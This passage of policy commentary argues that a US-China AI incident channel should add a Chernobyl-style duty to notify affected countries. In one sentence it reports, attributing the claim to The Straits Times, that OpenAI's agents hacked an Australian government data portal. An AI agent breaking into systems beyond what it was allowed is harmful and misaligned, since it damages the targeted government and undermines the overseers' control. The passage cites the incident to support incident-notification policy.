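The incident channel between the United States and China would be a good place to include a duty to notify other affected countries. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times, and a channel between only those two countries would not have alerted Australia. The convention adopted after Chernobyl requires a country to notify any state that its nuclear accident may affect. The United States and China could add the same duty for AI incidents without giving other countries a vote on how the channel works.
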